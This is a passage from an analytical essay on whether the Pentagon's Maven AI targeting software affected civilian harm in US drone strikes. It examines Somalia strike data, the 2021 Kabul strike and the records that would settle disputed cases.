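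The directive is secret, so its exact terms are uncertain. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded special operations in Africa, summarised the standards. AFRICOM called his summary inaccurate but would not supply a correct version (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that strikes were infrequent before the directive and rose dramatically after it.

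AFRICOM instead attributed the rise to its Somali partners becoming more capable and supplying more information for targets. It counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). That increase of about a third is much smaller than the jump from 64 to 153 in Airwars' comparison, probably in part because Airwars' earlier period includes more than a year under the stricter rules. The counting methods also differ. A monthly count would show whether strikes or civilian deaths rose again after December 2017 or stayed at the level they had reached that spring.

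Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the authority to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. It is unclear for how much of the later period Maven was in use, because troops in Somalia disconnected it at first.

Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. His narrower claim, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, is fair. But a moderate benefit could not have shown up in these figures. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the Somalia data cannot support that claim.

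### Data that could isolate Maven's effect

To compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether a machine detection contributed, which rules applied, who approved the strike and what investigators later found about the dead. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Comparing strikes from just before and just after troops disconnected the software could also help, since the rules and the enemy probably changed little from one week to the next. The comparison would be imperfect because troops are most likely to disconnect a detector when it is performing badly.

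Even complete data from Somalia might cover too few strikes to show whether Maven affects the share that are harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in that share from 14% to 20%, researchers would need about 600 strikes with Maven and 600 without. Airwars counted 217 in all four years. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports at least 104 US strikes in 2026 up to the end of November, a record. At that pace it would take more than ten years to reach 1,200. AFRICOM also stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

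Studying detections would be quicker than studying deaths, because analysts could compare several thousand of Maven's labels from Somalia with the original video without waiting for a strike. This would show how often the software mislabelled people and vehicles, but not how often a wrong label led to a death.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Military observers had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed he was preparing a bomb attack. They apparently mistook water containers for explosives. Public accounts attribute the misidentification to these observers, not to a machine detection.

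The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days later. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. His review of the video found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one.

The Kabul strike is a reason not to assume that the men at Barisha would have been safe if only people had been watching. The observers in Kabul watched for hours, far longer than the seconds that critics of machine-assisted targeting worry about, but they mistook ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. A detector might have helped them see their mistake if it had drawn a box around the child, but not if it had only labelled the car correctly.

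### The records that would settle the disputes

| Case | Most likely kind of error | What remains disputed | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Outdated record | Whether anyone skipped a check because they expected Maven to give a warning | The history of the database entry, any request for vetting, and the screens that reviewers saw |
| Barisha | Wrong status, if Barakat's account is right | Whether the men posed a threat, and whether Maven's detection led to the attack | The video, the detection with its time and coordinates, and the commander's radio messages |
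| Somalia | Unknown, since totals can't show what went wrong in a single strike | Whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm | A note in each strike file of whether a machine detection contributed |
| Kabul | Wrong status | Whether anyone should have faced punishment | None, because the military has reviewed the video and accepts that the victims were civilians |

The dispute over Minab should be the easiest to resolve. Investigators have interviewed the people involved, and the Pentagon could publish when staff opened the entry and what they checked without revealing how it collects intelligence. The entry's history would show whether the reviewers had access to the 2019 note. A record of their screens would show whether Maven displayed the age of the information. If it did, a mistaken expectation of further warnings would be harder to excuse.

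For Barisha, the video may still exist, since the military has reviewed the strike twice. The detection is less certain to have survived, because Maven was then two years old and its developers, who were often replacing the software, may not have kept each version's output. If the detection is lost, the video could still help establish whether the men were a threat, but not whether anyone would have noticed them without the software.
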